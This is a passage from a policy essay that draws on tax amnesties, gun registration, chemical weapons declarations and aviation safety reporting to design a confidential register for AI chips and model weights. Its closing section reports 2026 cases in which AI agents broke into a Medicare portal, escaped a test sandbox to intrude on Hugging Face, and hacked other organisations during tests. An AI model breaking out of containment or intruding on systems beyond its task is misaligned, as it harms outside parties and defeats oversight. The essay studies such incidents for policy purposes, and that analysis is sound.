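American deposits fell, but by less than those of the comparison group. Langenmayr acknowledges that the euro crisis may explain part of the difference in 2010.

Deposits are also an uncertain measure of evasion. The data cover centres such as the Cayman Islands, Hong Kong and Singapore but leave out Switzerland, which held 42% of the accounts declared in the 2009 programme. An American who moved hidden money from Zurich to Singapore would have raised the deposit total without evading any more tax. An owner who declared an account in the Cayman Islands and left the money there would not have lowered the total. The study is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not establish that the programme increased evasion.

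Langenmayr still concludes that governments can gain from leniency, because confessions save work. In Germany, where people who confessed paid tax and interest but no fine, Langenmayr surveyed tax offices and received 18 replies. On average, the offices needed about six and a half working days to assess a voluntary disclosure. Langenmayr estimates that without the owner's help, the same case would take about 56 days and cost €22,400 instead of €2,620. A typical disclosure brought in between €38,000 and €51,000. The estimates rest on a few officials' impressions, and about a sixth of the respondents thought disclosures made more work. But reconstructing an uncooperative developer's training runs from server logs could also take months, and a small AI regulator may have nobody to spare for it.

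### Registering newly banned rifles

In April 2013 Connecticut banned the sale of many semi-automatic rifles, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School. People who already owned such a rifle could keep it if they registered it by the end of the year. Most had broken no law, so the state was offering to let them keep their rifles rather than forgiving a crime. Keeping an unregistered rifle became a felony.

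The state police received about 50,000 applications. Haar (2014), *Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons*, a newspaper column, cites estimates from people in the gun industry that owners had registered between 15% and just under half of the affected rifles. The range is wide because estimates of the total number of these rifles vary.

Two estimates came from a trade association for the gun industry. The first started from 460,000 background checks on people buying rifles in Connecticut since 1998. About a quarter of rifles sold in that period were AR-15s, the best-known type under the ban, which gives 115,000. This figure leaves out private sales, and it may be too low because checks rose sharply in the years when AR-15s were most popular. The second estimate was 372,000 rifles that use large magazines, based on national sales and manufacturing figures applied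 to the state. Neither estimate excluded rifles that owners had since sold, destroyed or taken out of state.

Owners also had to declare magazines that hold more than ten rounds. By the deadline, 36,932 people had done so. Going by industry figures, the state had more than two million of these magazines, so those people would have had to own about 54 each to account for them all. Magazines have no serial numbers, so nobody can trace them from the factory to the owner.

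Connecticut made little effort to find unregistered rifles. The state could have compared its background-check records with the register and written to buyers missing from it, and Mike Lawlor, the governor's criminal justice adviser, thought the firearms unit might consider this. But he ruled out an aggressive search. In Cohen (2014), *New Law Stubs Toe On A Tough Unknown*, a radio report, he said the state knew no more about illegal guns than about illegal drugs. He also expected that otherwise law-abiding owners would probably avoid a felony conviction for a first offence. An owner who heard this could reasonably conclude both p and s were low.

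Some people registered because an undeclared rifle would be of little use to them. Joel Cramer, a gun dealer who thought the law pointless, told Cohen that he could not take an unregistered rifle out of the house to shoot it, so it would be a "$600 toy sitting in the closet". An AI developer has less reason to declare its chips on these grounds, since hidden chips can train a model as well as declared ones.

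Others refused on principle. One owner told a state senator that most of his friends had not declared their guns. He compared the law to Prohibition and agreed that not complying was civil disobedience. Gun-rights groups have long warned that a register makes later confiscation easier. They point to New York City, which began to register rifles in 1967 and in 1991 banned many models whose owners were already on its lists. It is unclear how many Connecticut owners stayed silent for this reason.

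Connecticut has not confiscated the registered rifles, but a 2023 law extended the rules to more guns. It required owners of weapons that earlier bans had exempted to obtain certificates by 1 May 2024. According to The Day's *Assault weapon deadline looming*, some of these guns may already have been registered in another way, and owners who obtain the new certificate generally cannot sell or transfer the gun within the state. This is a mild form of the ratchet effect, and owners who had expected the state to impose stricter terms over time were right.

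*Connecticut Will Accept Some Late Assault Weapons Registration Applications* (Connecticut Public, 2014) reports that the state accepted 160 rifle applications and 398 magazine declarations after the 2013 deadline, but only from people who had signed the forms by 1 January and posted them by 4 January. Anyone who came forward later would have had to admit to a felony.

New York and Illinois had similar trouble. By mid-2015, about 24,000 New Yorkers had registered some 44,000 weapons under the state's 2013 ban, while a common industry estimate put the total number of such weapons at around one million. In Illinois, about 29,000 people had registered by the deadline of 1 January 2024, just over 1% of the state's roughly 2.4 million firearm licence holders. The Illinois figure is weak evidence of how many people disobeyed, because most licence holders may have owned nothing they needed to register.

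### Governments that declared their weapons

Countries that join the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their chemical weapons, and international inspectors verify the declaration and oversee the weapons' destruction. Libya joined in 2004 as part of a bargain that ended years of diplomatic isolation. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent but left out a further stock, including several hundred filled artillery shells. Inspectors learned of this stock only in late 2011, when the government that replaced Muammar Gaddafi declared it.

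Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, which averted air strikes that the United States had threatened after a sarin attack near Damascus. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But inspectors later found traces of chemicals that the declaration did not explain, and Syria amended it many times. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. When that government fell in December 2024, the inspectors had still not accepted the declaration as complete. They have since suspected that more than 100 sites may have been involved in the weapons programme, several times as many as Syria had declared.

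Both declarations were worth having despite the omissions, because they led to the removal of large quantities of dangerous material. But a government can surrender most of its stock, gain the benefits of cooperation and still keep a reserve. Libya's hidden weapons became fully known only after the people who had hidden them lost power. Eight years after agreeing to give up his weapons programmes, Gaddafi was overthrown following a NATO bombing campaign. This may have made other governments less willing to accept such bargains, and North Korean officials have cited it as a reason to keep their own weapons programmes.

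Nuclear inspections have a longer record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well they detected violations. Most countries must declare all their nuclear material and its location. The early inspection system missed Iraq's secret programme and other hidden facilities, although the weapons programmes behind them all ended or were discovered before producing a weapon. Under a stronger system, inspectors can more easily investigate suspicious places, often with tips from intelligence agencies. Baker finds no known major failure of that system, but few attempts to cheat it are known, and a successful one might still be secret.

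Baker also observes that the strongest inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, inspectors at first checked only research reactors and later all of a country's nuclear facilities. This is a reason to start an AI register even if it is incomplete, provided the law lets officials close gaps later. But that flexibility could alarm developers, who might see the first modest form as a step towards harsher rules, much as some gun owners did.

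### What made owners more willing to declare

| Case | Chance of detection | Reason to trust the promise | Ease of hiding | Amount declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign bank accounts | Low before 2008, then rising, especially for Swiss accounts | Fixed terms and no prosecution for programme participants | Moderate: owners could move the money or use a shell company | About $100 billion of some $1,000 billion held offshore |
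| Connecticut rifles | Low, since the state did not search | Weak for owners who expected stricter laws | Easy | Between 15% and just under half, on poor estimates |
| Chemical weapons | Higher for factories than for small stocks | Depended on the goodwill of other governments | Hard for factories, easier for shells | Large stocks, with lasting omissions |

Connecticut's rifle owners may have declared a larger share of their rifles than account holders did of their offshore wealth, although they were less likely to be detected. But rifle owners paid no penalty to register and most obey the law in general, while an account holder in the 2009 IRS programme gave up a fifth of the account, so the table does not support a simple ranking. Comparing years within the offshore case is more informative, because the population is the same and its disclosures more than doubled in the year when the risk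 of detection rose.

The effect of trust is harder to judge because trust never varied independently of other factors. Account holders could read exactly what the IRS would charge, and most still preferred to declare quietly. They may have distrusted the IRS or just wanted to avoid the penalty. Gun owners had no discount at stake, so fear of future laws probably mattered more to them. A developer could worry about both penalties and future laws.

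Whether owners could hide their money in other ways also affected who came forward. Johannesen and colleagues cite research showing that some account owners responded to enforcement by moving money to less cooperative havens or hiding their ownership behind anonymous companies. The owners best able to do this were probably the richest and best advised, and every large AI developer is also well advised.

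### Lessons for chips

As with foreign bank accounts, someone other than the owner keeps a record of chips. If the few companies that make advanced chips had to report their deliveries, a regulator could check declarations against those reports, as the IRS could once foreign banks began to report. Connecticut's background checks were also such a record, but the state did little with them. The regulator would also need staff to make the comparison and write to companies that had not declared their chips.

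Publicity like the IRS's could also encourage companies to declare hidden chips. Suppose a regulator announces in January that it will receive all chip makers' delivery records in July, and that until then any company may declare hidden chips for a small fixed penalty. A company that saw a 20% chance of detection in January might expect an 80% chance in July. If the full penalty were $100 million, the expected penalty for staying silent would rise from $20 million to $80 million, and the company would have six months to declare its chips instead. Johannesen and colleagues suggest that the prospect of bank reports may have prompted some disclosures in 2009, years before the first reports were due.

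Developers could also make quiet disclosures. The company with the leased building might add its 2,000 chips to next quarter's filing as though it had just bought them. This would serve most of the register's purpose by telling the regulator where the chips were, but it would hide that they had been running unreported for eight months. The regulator could detect a quiet disclosure by checking when the chips were delivered. GAO suggested that the IRS do a similar check on bank accounts by auditing a random sample of newly reported ones and looking at when the owners had opened them.

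A regulator that mainly wants a complete list of chips might tolerate quiet disclosures, because heavy penalties would lead some companies to keep hiding their chips. But a company that had used its chips to train an unreported model could then reveal the hardware and keep the model secret. The regulator could therefore require companies to state what they had used the chips for before it waives the fine for declaring them late.

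Developers can move chips abroad, as people moved money. Shipping chips takes longer than a bank transfer and creates records, but developers can also rent chips abroad without moving anything. Foreign cloud providers that don't report their customers could serve the same purpose as uncooperative tax havens.

### Why weights are harder to draw out

Copies of model weights are closer to Connecticut's magazines, which had no serial numbers and could not be traced to their owners. The copies are even harder to count, because nobody outside a developer can guess how many it has made, while the gun industry had at least a rough idea of how many magazines were in the state.

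A bargain that requires the owner to give something up is also weaker for AI models, because they can be copied. An account holder who pays $200,000 to the IRS no longer has that money, and a government that hands over a tonne of mustard agent has a tonne less, but a developer that surrenders or deletes one copy of a model can keep an identical one on a disk in a safe. When Syria kept part of its weapons capability, it risked inspectors finding chemical traces in their samples, whereas a disk leaves no such traces outside the safe.

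An undeclared copy of a model's weights would also be more useful to its owner than Cramer's rifle in the closet. The company could run it privately on declared chips, or keep it in case the regulator later ordered the model's deletion. Fear of future rules is therefore especially damaging to the disclosure of weights, because a developer that expects a deletion order has a reason to set a copy aside before the register opens.

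In the offshore and Libyan cases, officials learned much of what they had missed from insiders or from new people in charge. Birkenfeld had worked for the bank that helped hide the accounts, and Libya's new rulers had no reason to protect Gaddafi's secrets. The equivalents for weights would be an engineer who saw the copying and a new owner or chief executive who finds an old backup. Langenmayr mentions people who inherit an offshore account and want to declare it. A company that buys an AI developer may be in a similar position. A safe-harbour assurance could give the buyer several months after the purchase to search the developer's storage and declare any copies it finds, without liability for the previous owner's silence.

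## How can a promise not to use information be made to bind?

A developer that declares an old backup of its model has to trust the government not to use that information against it for years, often under officials who had no part in the original promise. The government can make the promise in a policy statement, write it into a statute or let an outside body keep the declarations. Later officials could get round some of these arrangements much more easily than others.

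### An agency's own word

An agency can withdraw a promise that rests only on its own policy. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, agreed with NASA not to discipline anyone involved in an incident if at least one person involved reported it within five days. In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end this immunity.

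*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes the dispute that followed. Bond said that the immunity had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed. He found shortcomings in the FAA's equipment or procedures in another 40%.

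Bond did not intend to read the reports. They would stay anonymous, and the FAA would punish pilots only on evidence from other sources. Many people in aviation missed this. The president of the Air Line Pilots Association predicted that nobody would describe an incident in detail and then "have the FAA build a case against him". Bond's attack on one part of the promise had damaged trust in the part he meant to keep. He settled for a compromise after criticism from Congress and the industry.

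The European Commission's grace year for AI developers was also a promise made by policy. A regulator can make such a promise harder to withdraw by signing a contract with each company, as the EPA did with chemical companies in 1991. But a contract with one agency does not bind state prosecutors who did not sign it.

### Keeping a filing out of court

A statute is more secure, because only the legislature can change it. Congress passed one for American gun owners after the Supreme Court made a federal firearms register almost unenforceable against them.

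The National Firearms Act taxed machine guns, silencers, and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns. Anyone who had followed the Act when making or acquiring such a weapon did not have to register it, so the duty fell mainly on people who had already broken the law. They had to tell the Treasury their name, address and workplace, whether they had a felony conviction, and where they kept the gun.

In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the defendant was charged with possessing an unregistered firearm. Haynes argued that registering it would have forced him to incriminate himself, in violation of the Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution. The government answered that he had committed a separate offence by accepting a gun that no earlier owner had registered. The Supreme Court disagreed, finding that possessing an unregistered gun and failing to register it were the same offence, and that an owner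 who registered faced a "real and appreciable" danger of prosecution.

The government also asked the U.S. Supreme Court to preserve the register by forbidding officials to use the filings against owners. The justices declined to impose that restriction themselves. Congress had told tax offices to give state and local prosecutors lists of people who paid some of the related taxes, which was hard to reconcile with such a ban. The Court left the register in place but allowed owners to defeat a charge by claiming the privilege against self-incrimination. On the same day, it gave gamblers a similar defence to charges under a law that made them register and pay a tax.

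Congress responded that October with the bar on using firearms filings as evidence. It also moved the duty to register from people who received guns to those who made, imported or transferred them. Donald Freed and Shirley Jean Sutherland, charged with possessing unregistered hand grenades, argued that the new system still forced people to incriminate themselves. They also feared that California would use federal filings to prosecute them under its own law.

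In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new system. Buyers still had to supply fingerprints and a photograph, but doing so made them lawful owners, and prosecutors could not use the filing to prove a past or present crime. The justices refused to extend the protection to "a career of crime about to be launched". They also relied on an assurance from the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer in the case, that officials did not in practice show the filings to other law enforcement agencies. The protection therefore still depended partly on an administrative practice, which officials could change without asking Congress.

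In *Haynes*, the U.S. Supreme Court stressed that the old firearms form was aimed at a small group of people whom officials already suspected of crime, and distinguished it from regulatory programmes that apply to everyone in a field. An AI register would be closer to an ordinary regulatory programme if every large developer had to file, but a special form for developers with violations to confess would look more like the firearms register.

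### Evidence that officials find through a declaration

Suppose the company in the earlier example declares the 2,000 chips in its leased building. Use immunity would keep the declaration out of court, but an inspector could still visit the building, photograph the chips and use the photographs to seek a penalty. Derivative-use immunity would also exclude the photographs, because the inspector found the building through the declaration. Transactional immunity would rule out any penalty for the hidden chips, even if an employee had reported them independently.

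Congress has tried all of these for witnesses in criminal investigations. In 1892 the Supreme Court struck down an order to testify because the law protected only the witness's own words and let prosecutors use them to find other evidence. Congress switched to transactional immunity the next year. In 1965 the Court reviewed a law requiring Communist Party members to register, and again found the immunity inadequate because officials could use a registration as a lead. In 1970 Congress replaced transactional immunity with a ban on both direct and derivative use.

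Two years later, witnesses who had refused to testify before a grand jury in California challenged the new law. They argued that it would be difficult or impossible to show how compelled testimony had subtly helped a prosecutor, for instance by suggesting whom to interview. In *Kastigar et al. v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the challenge, holding that a ban on direct and derivative use protects a witness as fully as silence would. If prosecutors later bring a case against the witness, they must prove that all their evidence comes from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony".

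This burden of proof can defeat a case even when nobody quotes the testimony at trial. In 1987 Oliver North, a former White House aide, gave televised testimony to Congress under a grant of immunity. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because the testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial.

An AI regulator could prepare for this by recording what it already knows before it opens any declarations. If it deposited the chip makers' sales records with a court on Monday and read the declarations on Tuesday, it could later show that it already had evidence of the 2,000 chips. The company would want this record too, because it would show what officials had not known.

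With the earlier figures of a 20% chance of detection and a $100 million penalty, silence costs the company $20 million on average. If a law excluded only the declaration, officials who had read it might still find enough evidence to win seven times in ten, and declaring would cost an average of $70 million. A ban on derivative use would reduce this to $20 million, because officials could penalise the company only if they would have caught it anyway. Declaring would then cost as much as silence, plus the cost of registering. A regulator would therefore need to combine the ban with a lower penalty for companies that declare or a higher one for those that don't.

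Transactional immunity would give a company a stronger reason to declare, but it would also let companies escape punishment for violations that officials were about to discover. The FAA originally promised pilots this kind of immunity, and Bond wanted to replace it with protection for the report alone.

### Why AI companies depend on legislation

Haynes and the witnesses in *Kastigar* could bargain from a constitutional right to stay silent, which a company does not have. In 1906 the Supreme Court held that a corporation must let the state that created it inspect its books. The Court later applied the rule to trade unions and to a law firm with three partners. The Department of Justice (2019) quoted a trial court's ruling that the rule also covers limited liability companies.

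People who keep a company's records cannot refuse to hand them over on the ground that doing so would incriminate them. Randy Braswell traded in his own name until 1980, when he began to run his business through a company. In 1986 a grand jury demanded the company's records, and he argued that by producing them he would personally admit that they existed and that he had them. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he could have made this argument if he had still traded in his own name, but not as president of a company. Prosecutors could use the records against him, but not the fact that he had produced them.

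Four justices dissented in *Braswell*, and some legal scholars argue that the Fifth Amendment's protection of any "person" should include companies. Federal appeals courts have also split on whether the corporate rule still applies to former employees, according to *Former Corporate Employees and the Collective Entity Doctrine* (2025). An engineer who kept some of an AI developer's logs after resigning might therefore be able to withhold them in one part of the country but not in another.

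A government can thus order an AI company to declare everything without promising anything in return. It would still have trouble finding what the company left out, so it may want to offer a safe harbour anyway. But a court is unlikely to pressure it into offering one, as the Supreme Court did with the firearms register. AI companies would have only the protection the legislature chose to write. The firearms provision covers only natural persons, so it would not protect them.

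The executive who signs the declaration is a natural person, so she can refuse to answer questions about her own crimes. If the law protected only the company, an executive who had helped to hide the leased building might resign rather than sign.

### Limiting what regulators may do

A bar on evidence in criminal trials would do little for a company that mainly fears fines, inspections and new rules. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers more protection. It encourages companies to send the government signs of cyberattacks, such as the address of a malicious server. Federal, state and local bodies may not use this information to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement action. The Act also protects companies from lawsuits over sharing it.

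The protection covers only lawful activities, so a company that reveals its own violation may get little help from it. Officials may use the information to develop rules on the security of computer systems, so the ratchet effect can still occur. They may also use it to respond to a threat of death or serious economic harm, and to investigate several kinds of crime, including fraud and espionage. The 2022 statute on incident reports protects a reporting company better in one respect, because its bar on enforcement is not limited to lawful activities.

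The 2015 Act was also due to expire on 30 September 2025. Congress did not renew it in time, and it lapsed for about six weeks during a government shutdown. Congress then revived it until the end of January 2026 and later extended it to 30 September 2026. A company deciding whether to share information had to follow these votes, because the protection might lapse within a week.

Companies that had already shared information were safer, because the Act's protections continue after it expires for information the government obtained while it was in force. An AI register would need a similar provision. Otherwise, a developer could declare its chips under the law and face penalties based on that declaration as soon as the law expired.

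### A recipient that cannot punish

Officials cannot misuse information they never receive. The FAA came to this idea after its attempt to collect safety reports failed. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles Airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain and had reported it to their company. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines.

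The FAA set up a national reporting programme in April 1975, but the main aviation organisations opposed it. Eisenbraun traces their distrust to an earlier study of near-collisions in which pilots and others had supplied information. They believed the FAA had manipulated the data or left some of it out. They were also reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences.

The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and it wanted the data for its own research on human error. *ASRS*, NASA's history of the reporting system, calls the agency an "honest broker" between the regulator and the industry. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began work under NASA on 15 April 1976. The aviation organisations agreed to recommend the system to their members after the FAA made small changes, such as leaving the names of airlines out of the database.

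As Eisenbraun describes the original procedure, each form had a detachable strip with the reporter's name. NASA's analysts used the strip to phone about one reporter in six for more details. They then sent it back to the reporter as proof of filing and removed anything else that could identify the reporter, normally within 72 hours. They destroyed the original form after 45 days. After that, even a government that wanted to break the promise could not have found the name in NASA's files.

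The system has always had exceptions. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names attached. Under the original terms, the FAA could also punish recklessness, gross negligence and wilful misconduct if it learned of them independently. If a report revealed an urgent hazard, such as a slick runway, NASA could warn the authorities without naming the person who reported it.

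Under current FAA guidance, pilots must report an incident within ten days to receive limited immunity. The violation must have been inadvertent, and pilots with another violation in the previous five years do not qualify. If the FAA learns of the incident from another source, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or licence suspension. The guidance also bars the FAA from seeking, and NASA from giving the FAA, any information that would identify the people involved. A federal regulation now also bars the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, except in cases of crimes or accidents, so the promise no longer depends on an agreement between the two agencies.

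NASA received 16,000 reports in less than three years, more than twice the rate it had planned for. The number of reports a year rose from about 3,000 to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and the total since 1976 is more than 2 million, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. Reporting kept growing after the FAA had narrowed the immunity, which suggests that confidentiality mattered at least as much as immunity to many reporters. But air traffic grew too, and more people learned about the system. The number of reports doesn't measure what share of incidents people reported, and *ASRS* warns against treating the reports as a representative sample.

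An AI register needs to record who holds what, so it could not copy NASA's main safeguard. Even without names, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be easy to trace to its owner when only about 15 companies might have one. An independent registrar could instead keep two files, one listing the chips, models and copies and the other containing admissions of past violations. The registrar could give officials the list and destroy the admissions after checking them.

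The choice of registrar would also matter. Most pilots had no reason to fear NASA, but developers might doubt a registrar in the same department as the enforcement agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has relevant technical staff and no power to fine developers, but it is part of the Commerce Department, as is the Bureau of Industry and Security. A law could make this arrangement safer by naming the institute as the only recipient. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, legislation that named NASA helped build trust in the aviation system.

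### Promises that gave way

Confidentiality laws have sometimes failed when the government most wanted the information. Before the Second World War, American law limited the use of census answers to statistics, and presidential proclamations assured the public that answering could not harm anyone. In March 1942, after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress allowed the Commerce Department to share census records with other agencies for the war. The Census Bureau had also given the army detailed counts of Japanese Americans by area, which helped the army remove more than 110,000 people from the West Coast and detain them.

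Those counts contained no names. But the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer later found records showing that in 1943 the bureau also gave the Treasury the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The law allowing this sharing took effect after these people had answered the 1940 census, and it lapsed in 1947.

The IRS's promise of confidentiality weakened without any change in the law. For decades the agency encouraged immigrants without legal status to file tax returns, and federal law made those returns confidential. An exception let agencies request certain information for criminal investigations. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security relied on that exception when they agreed that immigration officials could ask the IRS for people's addresses.

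In May 2025 a federal judge in Washington refused to block the agreement because she read the exception as covering addresses for genuine criminal investigations. Immigration and Customs Enforcement then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000. In November another judge in the same court ruled that these transfers had broken the law. One reason was that the request named a single official as personally engaged in all the investigations, although the exception was meant for staff working on particular cases. She ordered the IRS to stop such sharing, but immigration officials already had the addresses. In February 2026 an appeals court upheld the first judge's refusal to block the agreement itself.

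The effect on tax filing is hard to measure because some immigrants left the country or lost their jobs in the same period. The Budget Lab at Yale projected in 2025 that the agreement would reduce federal revenue by about $313 billion over ten years. The projection depends on assumptions about how many people would stop paying taxes, so it is not evidence that they did.

AI developers are in a different position from immigrants who fear deportation, and they can afford better lawyers. But in a war or after a serious AI incident, a government would have strong reasons to want a list of the country's largest computing clusters. Officials might then ask Congress to lift the restrictions, as they did in 1942, or use an existing exception in far more cases than its drafters expected.

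### What a binding clause would have to say

A legislature could start with this sentence: "No federal, state or local authority may use a declaration, or evidence it finds because of the declaration, to penalise the company that filed it for an earlier violation." This would cover companies, civil fines and leads, each of which the firearms provision or the 2015 cyber law covers only in part. As in *Kastigar*, the clause should make the authority prove that its evidence came from another source, because the company cannot see the authority's files. It should also exclude declarations that are knowingly false or incomplete.

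#### Other agencies

Congress could bind both federal and state authorities, as it did in the cyber laws, but New York could not bind federal prosecutors or officials in California. In 1964 the Supreme Court held that federal prosecutors may not use testimony that a state has compelled under a grant of immunity, but it based this on the privilege against self-incrimination, which companies lack. If a company declared its chips under a New York safe harbour, the federal government could therefore use the declaration in a case against it. No American law could stop the European Commission from using a copy.

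The clause should therefore restrict who may receive a declaration as well as what they may do with it. The registrar could log every official who opened a file and notify the company within a few days, unless a judge allowed a delay. In the tax case, advance notice would have let people challenge each transfer before the IRS shared their addresses.

#### Private lawsuits

Customers or shareholders might also sue a company over facts in its declaration. The clause could follow the 2022 cyber statute, which keeps the report out of evidence but leaves ordinary records open to discovery. It probably should not also exclude all evidence that a private party finds because of the declaration. Suppose thieves copied customers' data from a poorly protected server, and the customers learned of the server only through the company's declaration. A full ban on derivative use could leave them without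 a remedy for harm the company caused.

If the customers can demand the server logs, the company still has some reason to hide the server. But if the legislature removed that reason completely, it would be giving away other people's legal claims, which was the main objection to the first draft of California's SB 813.

#### Later governments

One legislature cannot stop the next from repealing a law, but it can make repeal less attractive. The clause could provide that declarations keep the protection in force when the company filed them, as the 2015 cyber law does. A later legislature could repeal that provision too, but it would have to break the promise openly.

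Contracts could add a financial cost to breaking the promise. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the United States had to compensate three savings institutions after Congress withdrew favourable accounting rules that regulators had promised them by contract. If each developer had a similar contract with the registrar, Congress could still change the rules but might have to pay damages. The contract should set the damages in advance, because a developer would struggle to prove how much it had lost when officials used its declaration to write stricter rules.

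Destroying the admissions is safer than either of these, because a later government cannot use what no longer exists. The register of chip holdings has to be kept, so a developer would still be exposed to new rules based on how many chips it has, and no clause can fully remove that risk while the register is of any use.

#### Imminent danger

An exception for imminent danger needs a procedure as well as a narrow definition. The tax case shows that officials can apply even a limited exception to more than a million people at once. The clause could therefore require officials to convince a judge, separately for each company, that the exception applies. In an emergency, they could act first and go to the judge within two or three days.

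NASA can often deal with a hazard without revealing who reported it, but an AI regulator would have to know whose server was poorly protected. The safe-harbour clause could let officials order the company to secure the server without penalising it for the earlier failure. Ignoring the order would be a new violation that the safe harbour would not cover.

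## How openly have AI developers reported to governments so far?

No government is known to have promised AI developers leniency for declaring their chips or copies of their models, so nobody can compare what developers disclose with and without such a promise. The closest evidence comes from 2026, when several developers' models broke into other organisations' computers during training or tests, and the dates show how soon the companies told anyone. These cases involve reporting incidents rather than declaring chips or model copies, and the record leaves out incidents that nobody noticed or reported.

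CNA explained in September 2026 that no US federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model that has not yet caused concrete harm. Publicly traded companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data. But neither rule might apply to a privately held developer whose model broke into a website and took no personal data.

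### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some data that was not public. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task, such as online research, without a person directing each step.) Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what followed, using documents that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after looking back through billions of training and evaluation runs. The team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it.

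The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The government took nine days, until 19 September, to tell the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, which were among those who most needed to know. A regulator collecting declarations of AI holdings would have the same problem if it gave developers a general email address and no named official.

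Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone affected (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said staff had written to their technical counterparts because they had treated the matter as a technical one (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). The inquiry's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

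Kwon's explanation accounts for part of the delay. When OpenAI wrote, it said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and checking this must have taken time. But Services Australia could have closed the portal in the meantime, and Kwon conceded that the company should have passed on partial information.

OpenAI had no promise of leniency when it reported the breach. The Australian government was considering whether the break-in was illegal and had not yet introduced mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. Under Kaplow and Shavell's condition, a company should keep quiet if it is unlikely to be caught and would not get a lighter penalty for confessing, yet OpenAI reported. It may have cared about more than the legal penalty, or expected its staff or journalists, who were already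 looking into its agents, to reveal the breach. The case shows that a developer will sometimes disclose without a safe harbour, though slowly.

The officials also wanted discretion. On 18 September the head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month.

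OpenAI reported faster after this. It told the inquiry that it had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, and that it now monitored models in real time during training. It was also reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

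Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* reports that OpenAI said it learned of the problem only from Hugging Face's announcement, so it could hardly have reported the intrusion earlier. A promise of leniency might have encouraged the company to search its records sooner, but only if it had suspected there was something to find.

California's law did not require OpenAI to report its agents' intrusion into another firm. The state said the intrusion fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. In Europe, OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable under the AI Act, although similar incidents in future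 may not be. The only leniency available in Europe was the Commission's grace year, which would have given OpenAI little reassurance.

Outsiders reported further details. Reuters reported on 29 July that an OpenAI agent had also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, published an independent account in late August, but Mission Local points out that such investigators could examine the matter only because OpenAI gave them access. In early September Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. It is unclear when OpenAI learned of that incident, and therefore how much of the delay came from not noticing it rather than not disclosing it.

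In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) objects that developers largely decide how to disclose incidents and what reaches officials. The German case supports this criticism, but in the Medicare email a developer used the same discretion to tell a government something it might never have found.

### Other disclosures

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, according to the news agency Anadolu. Anthropic volunteered this without any known promise of protection. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among companies that reported incidents months after they happened.

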